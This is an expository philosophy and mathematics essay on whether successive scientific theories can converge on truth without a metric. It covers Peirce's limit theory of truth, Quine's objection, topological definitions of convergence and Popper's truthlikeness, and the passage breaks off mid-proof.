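# Can successive theories converge on a limit without a metric on theories?

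## What did Peirce mean by a limit of inquiry, and what was Quine's objection?

Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), an American logician and working scientist, founded pragmatism, the school of philosophy that explains a concept by the practical difference it makes. He explained a true opinion as one that investigators would settle on if they kept investigating long enough and by good methods. He often described this settled opinion as a limit, in the sense that π is the limit of the sequence 3, 3.1, 3.14, 3.141 and so on.

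In 1960 the American logician Willard Van Orman Quine objected to comparing theories with numbers that approach a limit such as π, because "nearer than" is defined for numbers but not for theories. Philosophers, logicians and statisticians have since tried to define this relation for theories or to do without it. The same question arises whenever people describe repeated correction as approaching a goal, including in the training of AI systems.

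### Peirce's claim

Peirce's best-known statement about truth, from an 1878 essay, is that it is the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate" (*Collected Papers* 5.407, meaning volume 5, paragraph 407). In 1.485 he wrote that inquiry, properly carried on, will either reach a fixed result or "approximate indefinitely toward that limit". In a 1901 dictionary entry (5.565), he held that a proposition can be true only if it does not profess to be exactly true. He added that scientists hope its error will keep shrinking, as the error of 3.14159 shrinks when someone calculates more decimal places. He called π itself "an ideal limit to which no numerical expression can be perfectly true".

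Legg (2014), in *Charles Peirce’s Limit Concept of Truth*, takes the mathematics literally. Peirce closely followed nineteenth-century work on infinity, including the explanation by Weierstrass and others of how an endless process can have a definite value as its limit. He also thought that mathematics supplies the other sciences with their basic concepts, so for him a mathematical account of truth was more than a figure of speech.

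Legg stresses that Peirce was clarifying what people mean by "true". To call a statement true is to expect that further inquiry will not overturn it, just as to call a table hard is, among other things, to expect that objects placed on it will not fall through. The "end" of inquiry therefore means its aim, not its last day. Bertrand Russell missed this when he objected that the last man on earth will be too busy keeping warm to have opinions wiser than ours. Peirce was idealising what scientists already do, much as a physicist does when reasoning about a frictionless plane.

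Legg also separates two claims. Peirce may hold that every question would be answered at some time or other, but it does not follow that there is a single time at which every question would have its answer. Similarly, if everyone has a loving father, it does not follow that one father loves everyone. Peirce needs only the weaker claim, which is about individual questions, whereas Quine put the matter in terms of whole theories.

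Peirce's own words give some support for that. Raïd and Belabas (2001), in *Quine critique de Peirce*, point to 5.609, where Peirce defined "ultimate" for the same dictionary. He described the ultimate state as the limit of an endless series of states that come indefinitely close to it, and on the whole closer and closer, perhaps without ever reaching it. He then applied this to a series of opinions, each replacing the last, which one may hope will tend more and more towards a limiting opinion.

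### The cube root of 2

Peirce worked out one numerical illustration in 5.574, a way of computing the cube root of 2 in which mistakes correct themselves. It starts with a column of any three numbers. Each new number is three times the sum of the last two, plus the number just before those two, and the column can be continued for as long as one likes. Dividing any number in the column by the one after it and adding 1 gives roughly the cube root of 2, and the approximation gets better further down the column.

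Starting from 0, 0, 1, the rule gives 3, 12, 46, 177 and 681. The estimates below approximate a true value of 1.25992105.

| Neighbouring terms | One plus their ratio | Distance from the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 12 | 1.25 | 0.0099 |
| 12 and 46 | 1.2609 | 0.00095 |
| 46 and 177 | 1.25989 | 0.000034 |
| 177 and 681 | 1.25991 | 0.0000092 |

A little algebra explains the result. Suppose the ratio settles at a fixed value *y*, so that each term is *y* times the next. If we scale four neighbouring terms so that the last is 1, the other three, going backwards, are *y*, *y*² and *y*³, and the rule becomes 1 = 3(*y* + *y*²) + *y*³. Adding 1 to both sides gives 2 = (1 + *y*)³, so 1 + *y* is the cube root of 2, whatever the three starting numbers were.

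Peirce was interested in what happens after a mistake. *(Beginning of) The First Rule of Logic, by C. S. Peirce* (Faunce, 2023) transcribes his table, which starts from 1, 0, 1 and runs down to 12,700, giving an estimate of 1.2599213. Peirce then repeated the calculation with a deliberate error, making the fifth term 16 instead of 15. The error grows, so that the next term is 61 instead of 58 and the last is 13,381 instead of 12,700. Yet the final estimate is 1.2599208, almost as good as the correct one. The differences between the two columns are 1, 3, 12, 46, 177 and 681, the same numbers as in the example above. The estimate barely changes because the error follows the same rule as the rest of the column, so its terms approach the same ratio. Peirce concluded that "reasoning tends to correct itself", in its premises as well as its conclusions.

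The rule does not work from every starting triple. Raïd and Belabas, a philosopher and a mathematician, point out that 0, 0, 0 yields only zeros and therefore no ratio, and that infinitely many triples containing irrational numbers never converge either. One such triple is 1, 0, and 1 minus the cube root of 2. Its estimates begin 1, −0.18, −0.85, −1.73, −6.24, 1.97.

This matters very little for the arithmetic. The only triple of whole numbers or fractions that fails is 0, 0, 0, and anyone who rounds the irrational numbers to decimals still gets the right answer. But Raïd and Belabas observe that convergence takes longer the closer the starting triple is to a bad one, so someone unlucky who keeps making new slips might never get near the answer. They see this as an amusing rebuke to Peirce's talk of destiny, and they seem right. The column's convergence is a theorem about one rule under stated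 conditions. Peirce has no comparable theorem about scientific method as a whole, and whether inquiry meets the conditions for correcting itself is partly a question of fact.

### Three senses of convergence

Peirce used "convergence" and similar phrases to mean different things. Liszka (2019), in *Peirce's convergence theory of truth redux*, sorts these meanings into approximation, a common destination and consensus, and blames much of the trouble over Peirce's theory on commentators who mix them up.

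Liszka treats approximation as the basic sense. It rests on the law of large numbers, by which a sample's average approaches the true value in the population as the sample grows. Peirce's example is a distant fire that someone guesses is three miles, or 5,280 yards, away. If people measured the distance with a yardstick a hundred times, their counts would differ but cluster around one number, and with a million trials the clustering would be more marked. The process need not improve at every step, and Peirce described the convergence that induction produces as irregular.

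Peirce also did not think that every observed quantity must have a limit. In the lecture manuscript *MS 473-474 (1903)*, he allowed that a ratio may seem to approach a value for a while and then fluctuate forever. He argued that enough observations would then reveal the size and period of the fluctuations. If those did not settle either, more observations would reveal the pattern of their variation, and so on without end. On this argument, experience still has some general character, but the particular number an investigator set out to find may not exist.

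Different inquiries have a common destination if they arrive at the same result. Peirce's example, again in 5.407, is the speed of light. One astronomer studies the transits of Venus and the aberration of the stars, another the oppositions of Mars and the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, while physicists use the laboratory methods of Fizeau and Foucault or compare electrical measurements. Their first results may differ, but as each of them perfects his method, the results "move steadily together toward a destined centre".

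Finally, consensus is agreement among investigators. Peirce's famous sentence about the fated opinion refers to this agreement, and Cheryl Misak, one of his leading defenders, treats it as the core of his view.

The three do not always occur together. An institution can produce consensus by punishing dissent, and Peirce listed authority among the bad methods of fixing belief. Laboratories that share an uncorrected fault can agree closely on a wrong figure. The three also differ in whether they need a notion of distance. Approximation needs one, and so does the speed of light example, but there the results are numbers, which already have a distance between them. Consensus does not need one if it only means that everybody ends up with the same opinion. But when Peirce wrote that differences of belief become "indefinitely small", his claim required a distance between beliefs.

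### Quine's objections

Quine's reply takes up less than a page of *Word and Object* (1960), at the end of the first chapter. He had just argued that people's only evidence is the stimulation, or "irritation", of their sensory surfaces, and that this evidence leaves much of science undetermined. Scientific method narrows the choice by favoring simplicity and old ideas. Peirce, he wrote, was tempted to define truth outright as the ideal theory that people approach as a limit when they apply the canons of scientific method unceasingly to continuing experience (p. 23). Quine then raised several objections, most of which begin by granting what the previous one denied.

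Peirce's definition presupposes a finished set of rules for doing science, and Quine doubted that anyone could draw up such a set once and for all. In the same sentence he also objected to the appeal to an infinite process, but he did not develop this objection. It seems weak on its own, since the decimal expansion of π is also an infinite process and has a definite limit.

Quine found "a faulty use of numerical analogy in speaking of a limit of theories". He argued only that the notion of a limit depends on that of "nearer than", "which is defined ...". He did not try to prove that "nearer than" could not be defined for theories.

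**No unique limit.** Suppose we set both difficulties aside and identify truth with the ideal result of applying scientific method to all the sensory evidence humans will ever have. Quine saw no reason to expect only one such result and thought it more likely that countless theories would tie for first place. This objection concerns the actual course of science, and it would stand even if someone had defined nearness between theories.

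Lastly, even if there were one best total theory, it would not tell us which individual sentences are true. Quine was a holist. He held that we test sentences against experience as a connected body, not one by one. He thought a sentence has no meaning apart from its theory unless it is tied quite directly to sensory stimulation, so it generally makes no sense to ask whether one of our sentences also occurs in the final theory. Raïd and Belabas imagine a schoolchild who asks whether a certain sentence is true. On the definition Quine attacked, the child would have to learn the final theory before knowing what quality people ascribe to the sentence when they call it true. Quine preferred to speak of truth from inside the theory we now hold, where to say that "Brutus killed Caesar" is true is just to say that Brutus killed Caesar.

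Quine raises each new objection after granting, for the sake of argument, that the previous one can be met, so answering one does not answer the others. Even with a flawless definition of nearness between theories, the sequence of actual theories could have several limits, or none.

Liszka thinks Quine misread Peirce. On Liszka's reading, the results of inductive testing approximate to the truth, not the hypotheses under test. This fits the examples of the fire and the speed of light very well, but it fits less well with the definition of "ultimate", where Peirce wrote of a series of opinions. Quine's objection matters whether or not he read Peirce correctly, because many people who are not interpreting Peirce also say that science is getting closer to the truth.

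### What a limit of numbers requires

The definition of a limit for numbers shows what is missing for theories. A sequence of numbers *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on has the limit *L* when, for every positive number ε, there is a stage after which every term differs from *L* by less than ε. In the cube-root table, the estimates differ from the true value by less than 0.001 from the second row on, and by less than 0.00001 from the fourth. Peirce stated his own law of approximation in much the same way. For any degree of error, he held, some approximation is the last to be off by that much, though nobody can be certain when it has come.

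This definition does not require each term to improve on the last. A sequence may move away from its limit and return, as long as, for any given bound, its gap from the limit eventually stays within that bound. The definition does require a way to compare gaps. Quine's phrase "nearer than" was apt, since one can restate the definition using only that comparison. *L* is the limit if, for any number *b* other than *L*, all the terms from some stage on are nearer to *L* than *b* is.

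We can tell which of two numbers is nearer to a third by subtracting. A metric generalizes this by assigning a numerical distance to every pair of items. The distance must be zero only between an item and itself, and it must be the same in both directions. The distance between two items must also never exceed the sum of their distances to a third, a condition called the triangle inequality.

In logic, a theory is a set of sentences closed under logical consequence, so whatever follows from sentences in the set is also in the set. A theory can equally be treated as the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, in which all those sentences are true. Peirce's "opinion" is often just the answer to one question, and Quine's "theory" can be something looser, a whole way of organising experience. The target of a sequence of theories is the theory it is supposed to approach. For Peirce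 the target would be the truth, and the set of all true sentences in a fixed language is itself a theory. A theory may entail the target, follow from it or contradict it, but none of these logical relations is a distance.

The distance between numbers can sometimes be used to define convergence of theories. Raïd and Belabas consider a theory that is only a function, giving a predicted number for each setting of the measured quantities. Such theories converge on a target function if, at every setting, their predictions converge on the target's value. Raïd and Belabas rightly call this an extreme simplification. It works only if the list of quantities stays the same from the first theory to the last, whereas scientists keep introducing new ones. It also leaves out all of a theory's claims about what exists, a serious omission for Peirce, who wanted to explain reality as what the final opinion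 is about.

Convergence still requires a metric even if nobody knows the limit in advance. Raïd and Belabas suggest that one might identify the truth about the speed of light with the series of answers that science gives, just as mathematicians can identify a real number with the sequences of fractions that converge on it. But mathematicians must already measure the distances between fractions to say that they converge on anything.

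To meet Quine's second objection, someone must therefore either define "nearer than" for theories in general, including theories that differ over which quantities there are, or define a limit of theories without using that relation. Raïd and Belabas note in passing that mathematicians have long had limits of the second kind, for collections of items with no distances between them. Can theories have a limit in that sense, and could Peirce recognise it as the truth?

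## Does a limit require a metric?

A limit does not require a metric. Mathematicians define limits for collections with no distances between their items, and for some of these collections no metric would produce the same limits. Quine was therefore wrong to say that every limit depends on "nearer than". But defining a limit of theories still requires choosing what counts as close to a theory, and this choice determines which sequences converge.

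### Limits from open sets

For numbers, the definition of a limit uses tolerances, the small numbers ε. A topology replaces these tolerances with a list of subsets of a collection, called the open sets. The empty set and the whole collection must be open. The union of any number of open sets, even infinitely many, must also be open, as must the overlap of finitely many. *Stationaere Kurven auf endlichdimensionalen Mannigfaltigkeiten* (2026), a German text on the mathematics of curves, introduces topologies as a more general structure that supplies a notion of nearness.

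An item *L* is a limit of a sequence if every open set that contains *L* also contains all the terms from some stage on. Raïd and Belabas give this definition in reply to Quine. For numbers, a set is open if it contains a small interval around each of its members, and the definition then agrees with the ε definition. Nagel (2013) shows in *Set theory and topology* that the two kinds of definition also agree for any pseudometric, a distance that can be zero between different items.

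The word "finitely" matters in the rule about overlaps. The open intervals around 0 have only 0 in common. If the set containing just 0 were open, a sequence could converge on 0 only by reaching it. Convergence requires a sequence to eventually meet any finite list of tolerances at once, but not all possible tolerances at once.

Distances also contain more information than is needed to define limits. Doubling every distance, for example, leaves every limit unchanged. *Notes on completely positive maps and continuous-time Markovian CP evolution* (2025) uses rescaling to illustrate that many metrics determine the same topology, and treats convergence as a property of the topology.

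Limits can even be defined without starting from open sets. *A convergence on Boolean algebras generalizing the convergence on the Aleksandrov cube* (2013) starts by assigning limits to sequences. If no sequence has more than one limit, every constant sequence converges to its constant value, and every subsequence of a convergent sequence has the same limit, then with one further rule about subsequences, there is always a topology that gives exactly those limits.

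### What the choice of topology decides

Every collection has a discrete topology, in which every subset is open. The set containing only the target is then open, so a sequence converges on the target only if every term from some stage on is the target. Every collection also has a trivial topology, in which only the empty set and the whole collection are open. The whole collection is then the only open set containing any given item, so every sequence converges on every item.

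In the discrete topology, science converges on the truth only if it finds the exact truth and keeps it, which rules out the endless approach that Peirce described. In the trivial topology, every sequence of theories converges on every theory, true or false. The claim that theories have a limit therefore means very little until someone names a topology and gives a reason for choosing it.

Physicists have run into a similar problem. Stephen Hawking and others proposed that a property of spacetime is physically significant only if it is stable, which means roughly that sufficiently similar spacetimes share it. Fletcher (2014), in *Similarity, Topology, and Physical Significance in Relativity Theory*, replies that whether a property is stable depends crucially on the choice of topology. Some physicists have therefore looked for one topology that is right for every inquiry. Fletcher recommends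 choosing a topology based on the details of each type of problem.

That is sensible advice for spacetimes, but it is awkward for Peirce. If truth is by definition the limit of inquiry, changing the topology could change which theory is true. Someone who thinks truth is fixed independently of inquiry has less to worry about, because the topology affects only what counts as approaching it.

### A sequence of theories with a limit

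Take a language with infinitely many atomic sentences *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on, none of which follows from or contradicts any combination of the others. Each might report the result of one experiment. Suppose they are all true, so the target is the theory that contains all of them. Let theory *n* contain the first *n* of these sentences and the negations of all the rest, so that theory 2 contains *p*₁, *p*₂, "not *p*₃", "not *p*₄" and so on.

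Theories 1 to 49 are wrong about *p*₅₀, and every later theory is right about it. The same is true of any other atom, at its own stage. Compound sentences such as "*p*₃ and not *p*₇" contain only finitely many atoms, so the sequence eventually settles them as well. This is pointwise convergence. In the corresponding topology, an open set around a theory must include every theory that agrees with that theory on some finite list of sentences. This definition uses neither numbers nor comparisons of distance.

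Yet theory *n* is wrong about infinitely many atoms, however large *n* is. Each question gets its final answer at some stage, but no single stage settles them all. This pointwise convergence matches the weaker claim that Legg thinks Peirce needs. The stronger claim, with a single stage for all questions, would be uniform convergence. Pointwise convergence helps someone who cares about one experiment and can wait, but not someone who wants to know whether today's theory is mostly right.

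Logicians use the same idea for richer languages. *A Model Theory Approach to Structural Limits* (Nešetřil and Ossona de Mendez, 2012) describes elementary convergence for sequences of mathematical structures. A sequence converges in this sense if, for each sentence of first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"), there is a stage after which either every structure satisfies the sentence or none does. The corresponding topology is on complete theories, meaning consistent theories that contain, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation.

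A first-order language whose only predicate is identity can express only how many things there are. Its complete theories are "exactly one thing", "exactly two things" and so on, plus the theory that there are infinitely many things. The sequence that starts with one thing and adds one at each step converges on the theory with infinitely many, because for every *k*, "there are at least *k* things" is true from stage *k* on. Every theory in the sequence describes a finite world but the limit does not, so a limit can lack a feature that all the terms share.

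Laws cause a more serious difficulty, because a sequence can converge on the truth about every particular case while its limit is wrong about the law. Suppose that *p*₁ attributes some property, such as being electrically neutral, to one named object, *p*₂ attributes it to another, and so on, and that these are all the objects there are. Then "everything is neutral" is true. But if we add "all" and "some" to the language, each theory *n* must contain the negation of that law, since it contains "not *p*ₙ₊₁". The sequence eventually gets each instance right, so its limit contains every instance along with "something is not neutral". First-order logic allows this combination because no finite number of instances contradicts the claim that something else is an exception.

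Having some limit is also easier than it sounds. The topology on complete theories is compact, as Nešetřil and Ossona de Mendez explain. So if the language has only countably many sentences, any sequence of complete theories, even one picked at random, contains an infinite subsequence that converges. To find one, we start with the first sentence of the language. Infinitely many theories in the sequence contain it, or infinitely many contain its negation, so we can keep an infinite batch that agrees on it. We repeat this inside the batch for the second sentence, then the third, and so on, and pick one theory from each successive batch, always further along the original sequence. The chosen theories converge to a consistent limit. Defenders of Peirce need the whole sequence to converge to the truth.

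Real theories are incomplete because they leave many questions undecided. *A Logical Framework for Convergent Infinite Computations*, by Li, Ma and colleagues, uses a definition of a limit that still works for incomplete theories. Wei Li proposed the definition in 1992 for sequences of first-order theories, and the article applies it to sequences of logic programs. A sequence has a limit if every sentence that belongs to infinitely many of its theories also belongs to every theory from some stage on. Those sentences make up the limit. If the theories alternate between containing *p* and leaving it undecided, there is no limit.

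This definition should be applied to theories closed under consequence, not to lists of axioms. Suppose a physicist writes the same theory with the single axiom "*p* and *q*" in odd years and with the two axioms *p* and *q* in even years. The theory never changes, but the lists have no limit. A limit of closed theories is also closed, because a proof uses only finitely many premises, and from some stage on every theory contains all of them.

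Mormann, in *Truthlikeness for Theories on Countable Languages*, takes a geometrical approach and treats the logical space of theories as a Vietoris space. Each theory corresponds to the set of complete theories that extend it, and the Vietoris topology is a standard way of defining nearness between such sets. Here it produces the same convergent sequences as Li's definition.

### Distances between theories

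The "nearer than" that Quine found missing is easy to supply for the language with atoms *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. We can define the distance between two complete theories as 1/2ᵏ, where *k* is the number of the first atom they disagree about, or 0 if they agree about every atom. Theory 1 is then at distance 1/4 from the truth, theory 2 at 1/8 and theory 3 at 1/16. The triangle inequality holds because if *A* agrees with *B* on the first five atoms, and *B* agrees with *C* on them, then *A* agrees with *C* on them too. A sequence of theories converges in this metric exactly when it converges pointwise.

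But its rankings are hard to take seriously. Theory 1, which is right only about *p*₁, has infinitely many mistakes and is at distance 1/4 from the truth. A theory that is wrong only about *p*₁ has one mistake but is at distance 1/2, so it counts as further away. Swapping the numbers of the first two atoms swaps these distances and reverses the ranking, even though nothing about the world has changed.

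Which sequences converge does not depend on how the atoms are numbered. To converge, a sequence must eventually agree with the target on every finite list of atoms, and a finite list is still finite after renumbering. This metric is therefore safe for talking about limits, but if it places one theory nearer the truth than another, that may reflect only the order in which the atoms were listed.

We could just as easily put any two different theories at distance 1, which gives the discrete topology. *Distances between formal theories* (Friend, Khaled et al., 2018) gives a more interesting general recipe. We choose what counts as a minimal change from one theory to another and which theories count as equivalent. The distance between two theories is then the fewest changes needed to get from one to the other.

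They suspect that defining a minimal change as the addition or removal of one axiom gives a distance of limited interest, because any finite number of axioms can be joined by "and" into one, so a finite distance would seem never to exceed two. They prefer to count concepts. By that measure, the distance between classical and relativistic kinematics (the theories of motion before and after Einstein's special relativity) is one, because only the concept of a class of observers at absolute rest separates them.

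This comparison is informative, but it does not allow an endless approach to a limit. Every distance is a whole number or infinite, so a theory within one half of the target must be at distance zero, which means the two are equivalent. A sequence therefore converges only if it eventually reaches the target or a theory equivalent to it.

The share of atoms that a theory gets wrong looks like a more natural measure. Since there are infinitely many atoms, we take the share among the first *N* and find its limit as *N* grows, or the highest value it keeps coming close to if it does not settle. *Coarse computability, the density metric, Hausdorff distances between Turing degrees, perfect trees* (2021) studies a distance of this kind between sets of numbers, and we can apply it to theories by numbering the atoms and treating each theory as the set of numbers of the atoms it contains. The distance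 is a pseudometric, because different theories are at distance zero if they disagree on only a negligible share of atoms. A sequence can therefore have more than one limit, but all its limits are at distance zero from one another.

By this measure, the successive theories make no progress. Theory *n* is wrong about all but *n* of the atoms, so its share of mistakes is always 1. A person who never gives up the theory that is wrong only about *p*₁ has a share of 0 and counts as having converged on the truth. Under pointwise convergence, the successive theories converge on the truth and this person does not.

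| Topology | Does theory *n* converge on the truth? | Does the constant sequence that is wrong only about *p*₁ converge on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Yes | Yes |
| Pointwise | Yes | No |
| Share of mistakes | No | Yes |
| Discrete | No | No |

If we use the share of mistakes, even which sequences converge can depend on how we number the atoms. A theory that is wrong only about the square-numbered atoms (*p*₁, *p*₄, *p*₉ and so on) has a share of 0, because squares become rare among large numbers. If we renumber the atoms so that those mistakes occupy every odd place, the share becomes one half.

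Quine's objection is weak if it means only that there is no distance between theories. It is much stronger if it means that distance can be defined in too many ways, with no obvious reason to prefer one. Work on measures of truthlikeness is largely a search for such a reason.

### Limits from "nearer than" alone

Quine asked for a "nearer than" relation, which is weaker than a metric. Suppose we can rank all theories by their nearness to a target, allowing ties but without assigning distances. The target is nearer than every other theory. We can then define a limit as we do for numbers. A sequence of theories tends to the target if, for any theory other than the target, all terms from some stage on are nearer the target than that theory is.

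*Comparative concept similarity over Minspaces* (2009) discusses a logic for such comparisons. It adds just one connective to propositional logic, for comparing how similar things are to instances of different concepts. When its sentences describe arbitrary spaces with distances, this logic includes a standard logic of topological spaces.

The definition has an odd consequence if some rival is nearest, meaning that no other rival is nearer the target. Only the target can then be nearer than that rival, so a sequence must reach the target to tend to it. If there are finitely many theories, some rival is always nearest. A sequence can therefore tend to the target without reaching it only if there are infinitely many theories, including some as near the target as one likes.

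Scientists and philosophers often describe convergence as each theory being nearer the truth than the last. Even for numbers, such steady improvement is neither necessary nor sufficient for convergence on a particular value. Each term of the sequence 1 + 1/*n* (2, 1.5, 1.33, 1.25 and so on) is nearer 0 than the one before it, but the sequence tends to 1, and 1/2 is nearer 0 than any of its terms.

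Theories can behave in the same way. If we change each theory *n* to contain "not *p*₁" but leave it otherwise the same, then each theory corrects one mistake of its predecessor and makes no new ones, but the sequence converges on a theory that is wrong about *p*₁.

A sequence can converge without getting closer to its limit at every step. The sequence 1, 1/4, 1/3, 1/16, 1/5, 1/36, ..., whose *n*th term is 1/*n* when *n* is odd and 1/*n*² when *n* is even, tends to 0, although every step from an even-numbered term to the next one moves away from 0. Setbacks in the history of science therefore do not show that science fails to converge, even if they never stop. Peirce's phrase "on the whole closer and closer" is compatible with such setbacks.

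Real rankings of theories are usually partial, and then the definition fails. For complete theories in the language of atoms, it seems safe to count *A* as nearer the truth than *B* if *A*'s mistakes are some but not all of *B*'s. By this rule, theory 6 is nearer than theory 5. But theory 5 and the theory that is wrong only about *p*₁ have no mistakes in common, so neither is nearer.

If the rival is the theory that is wrong only about *p*₁, another theory can be nearer the truth than it only by having no mistakes at all. No sequence can therefore tend to the truth without reaching it, so the ranking gives the discrete topology again.

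We might relax the definition to require only that, from some stage on, the rival is not nearer than the terms. Theory *n* then tends to the truth. Any rival is wrong about some atom, say *p*₂₀, and from theory 20 on the terms are right about that atom, so the rival cannot be nearer. But the constant sequence that is wrong only about *p*₁ also tends to the truth by this rule, even though it never corrects its mistake, because no rival is nearer than it is. If the ranking covers every pair and no rival is nearest, the strict and relaxed definitions agree. With a partial ranking, the strict definition can be far too strict and the relaxed one far too lax.

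### When there is only one limit

Peirce usually wrote of *the* final opinion, so a sequence of theories with several limits would not suit him. Raïd and Belabas point out that a topology alone does not rule this out. If every open set that contains either of two items *A* and *B* contains both, then every sequence that converges on *A* also converges on *B*, even the constant sequence *A*, *A*, *A* and so on. We must therefore at least require that, for any two items, some open set contains one but not the other.

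A sequence can have more than one limit even if, for any two points, each lies in an open set that excludes the other. In the cofinite topology on the whole numbers, the open sets are the empty set and every set that leaves out only finitely many numbers. This topology meets the condition because the set of all numbers except 7 is open and contains every other number, and the same is true for any number in place of 7. But the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on converges on every number. Any open set around 7, for example, leaves out only finitely many numbers, so the sequence eventually passes all of them and stays in the set.

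A similar case arises among theories. Suppose each neighborhood of a theory consists of all the theories that contain some finite list of its sentences, whatever else they contain. Two different theories differ over some sentence, so some open set contains one but not the other. But a sequence that converges on a theory also converges on every weaker theory, because the stronger theory contains all of the weaker one's sentences. Every sequence converges on the theory that contains only logical truths. This topology suits someone who only wants to know whether inquiry eventually includes the truth, but it cannot give Peirce a unique final opinion.

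The Hausdorff condition is enough to ensure that a sequence has at most one limit, even without a metric. It requires that any two different items each lie in their own open set, and that the two sets do not overlap. If a sequence converged to both items, its terms would eventually have to be in both sets, which is impossible. Complete theories meet the condition under pointwise convergence. If two of them differ, one contains some sentence *s* and the other contains "not *s*". The theories that contain *s* form an open set, as do those that contain "not *s*", and no consistent theory is in both.

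Every metric also meets the condition, because the triangle inequality prevents a sequence from converging on two limits. *Properties of distance spaces with power triangle inequalities* (2016) states the usual definition of convergence for distances in general, including those that break this inequality. Under that definition, a sequence whose *n*th term is at distance 1/*n* from both *A* and *B* converges on both, even if *A* and *B* are at distance 1 from each other. The triangle inequality rules this out because it requires the distance between *A* and *B* to be at most 2/*n* for every *n*, and 2/*n* is less than 1 once *n* is greater than 2.

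Peirce may not always have needed a single limit. Ishida (2012), in *C.S. Peirce's Convergence Theory of Truth*, argues that critics have relied on an optical picture of convergence, with rays of light directed at one focus. He holds that Peirce's mathematical conception is more flexible and does not exclude convergence to several elements at once.

The Hausdorff condition also does not resolve Quine's worry about ties. It ensures that a sequence of theories has at most one limit, but two communities could apply the same scientific method to the same evidence and produce different sequences, each with its own limit. No topology can force those limits to be the same unless it makes convergence so easy that having a limit means nothing.

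### Theories as functions

In one model, Raïd and Belabas treat a theory as a function that gives a predicted number for each setting of the measured quantities. Convergence is again pointwise, but with numbers in place of "yes" and "no". They illustrate it with Fourier series, which build up a function by adding waves of shorter and shorter wavelength. If the function is sufficiently regular, the waves become smaller and smaller, so each one makes a finer correction to the sum so far.

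The corrections may still leave large errors somewhere. For example, a target might be 1 for half of a cycle, −1 for the other half, and 0 at the jumps between them. The sum of any finite number of waves changes smoothly and passes through 0 at each jump, so very close to a jump it is still near 0 where the target is already 1 or −1. Adding more waves narrows this region, and the prediction at each setting converges to the right value, but the largest error across all settings never falls below 1.

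No metric on functions could produce exactly the pointwise limits. Let the target be the function on the numbers between 0 and 1 that is 1 at every fraction and 0 at every irrational number. It is the limit, as *m* grows, of functions that are 1 only at fractions with denominators up to *m*, and 0 elsewhere. Each of those is in turn a limit of continuous functions with narrower and narrower spikes at the chosen fractions. If there were a suitable metric, we could pick, for each *m*, a continuous function within 1/*m* of the *m*th stage, and these functions would converge on the target. But a theorem of the French mathematician René Baire implies that no sequence of continuous functions converges pointwise on this target, so the metric cannot exist.

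The model uses distances between numbers, but not between whole theories. This answers Quine's objection for any science whose theories differ only in the values they predict for a fixed list of quantities.

Scientists do change the list of quantities, but old and new theories can sometimes still be compared when a quantity is added. A gas law that ignores the size of molecules can be rewritten as a function that takes molecular size as an input and gives the same prediction for every size. The old and new theories can then be compared for all input values. This works only if the new theory keeps the old quantities. Modern chemistry has no counterpart, for any input values, to a function of the amount of phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning materials released.

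The philosopher Hilary Putnam, whom Raïd and Belabas quote, thought the difficulty might disappear if fundamental physics stopped having revolutions. Physicists might then have good reason to believe that any correct theory must use certain quantities and have laws of certain mathematical forms. This could give a precise sense to the claim that earlier theories approximated the final one, just as Newtonian physics is now approximately true from the standpoint of general relativity.

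Raïd and Belabas find it strange for a concept of truth to become precise only if certain events happen, especially when nobody could establish that those events had happened. This is a good objection to defining truth as a limit. It is weaker against someone who only calls Newton's theory a good approximation, because general relativity already provides the quantities for that comparison.

Kelly, a philosopher who uses topology to study inquiry, handles a changing list of quantities differently. In a set of lecture slides, he asks which of two worlds with different causal structures is more similar to a third, and calls the idea of measuring this "nice, but hopeless". His topology avoids the need for such a measure. Within one model, where the structure is fixed, closeness depends on the numerical values in the usual way. Worlds in different models are separate and never count as close to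 each other.

In a topology of this kind, a sequence of theories converges only if it eventually settles permanently on the target's model and its numerical values then converge. The sequence has no limit if scientists keep replacing their basic quantities forever, but it can have one if they stop at the right ones. This kind of convergence does not require deciding whether the phlogiston theory was nearer the truth than the theory it replaced, although people who say that science has made progress usually mean to make such comparisons.

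## Can one false theory be nearer the truth than another?

There are eight planets in the solar system. Someone who thinks there are nine is wrong, but seems much less wrong than someone who thinks there are nine billion. Philosophers have found it hard to turn such judgments into a general definition. Karl Popper made the first serious attempt in 1963, but his definition turned out never to rank one false theory above another. Later definitions do rank false theories, but in different orders, mainly because they differ in how they weigh a theory's mistakes against the amount of information it contains.

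### Why progress needs a ranking

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) traces the problem to three claims that many philosophers want to combine: inquiry aims at the truth, it makes progress towards that aim, and our theories, past and present, are probably all false. If all false theories were equally far from the truth, replacing one with another could never be progress. Anyone who accepts all three claims must therefore hold that some false theories are nearer the truth than others.

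Physicists once thought that atoms were fundamental, and then for a time that protons, neutrons and electrons were the fundamental parts of atoms. The second view was also false, but it seems nearer the truth. A topology on theories can establish that a sequence of theories converges on the truth without establishing whether the second theory is nearer the truth than the first.

Popper needed to compare false theories by their nearness to the truth more than most, because he held that scientists can refute theories but never establish them. On its own, that view makes the history of science a list of failures. Cevolani and Festa (2021) explain that he introduced truthlikeness to make sense of inquiry as an increasing approximation to "the whole truth".

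Truthlikeness differs from probability because it is closeness to the whole truth. "Either there are eight planets or there are not" is certain to be true, but it gives no information about the solar system. The false claim that there are nine planets seems nearer the whole truth. The more content a theory has, the less probable it is, so someone who wanted only probable theories would end up with theories that have no content.

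### Popper's definition

Popper called the set of a theory *A*'s true consequences its truth content, *A*ₜ, and the set of its false consequences its falsity content, *A*𝒻. On his definition, *A* is nearer the truth than theory *B* if *A* has all of *B*'s true consequences (*B*ₜ ⊆ *A*ₜ), *B* has all of *A*'s false consequences (*A*𝒻 ⊆ *B*𝒻), and at least one of these inclusions is strict.

This uses only inclusion between sets of sentences, with no numbers. If it had worked for all theories, it would have been the "nearer than" that Quine had found missing for theories three years earlier. It does work for true theories. For example, if a language has three atomic sentences, "it is hot", "it is rainy" and "it is windy", and all three are true, then "hot and rainy" is nearer the truth than "hot", because it has more true consequences and neither has any false ones.

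In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that the definition fails for false theories. In *Popper on Truthlikeness*, Oddie (1986) also cites a 1974 paper by Harris and mentions that Hempel proved a slightly more restricted result in 1970 but did not publish it.

*Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani 2022) gives a short proof. Let *A* and *B* be false theories, and let *f* be a false consequence of *A*.

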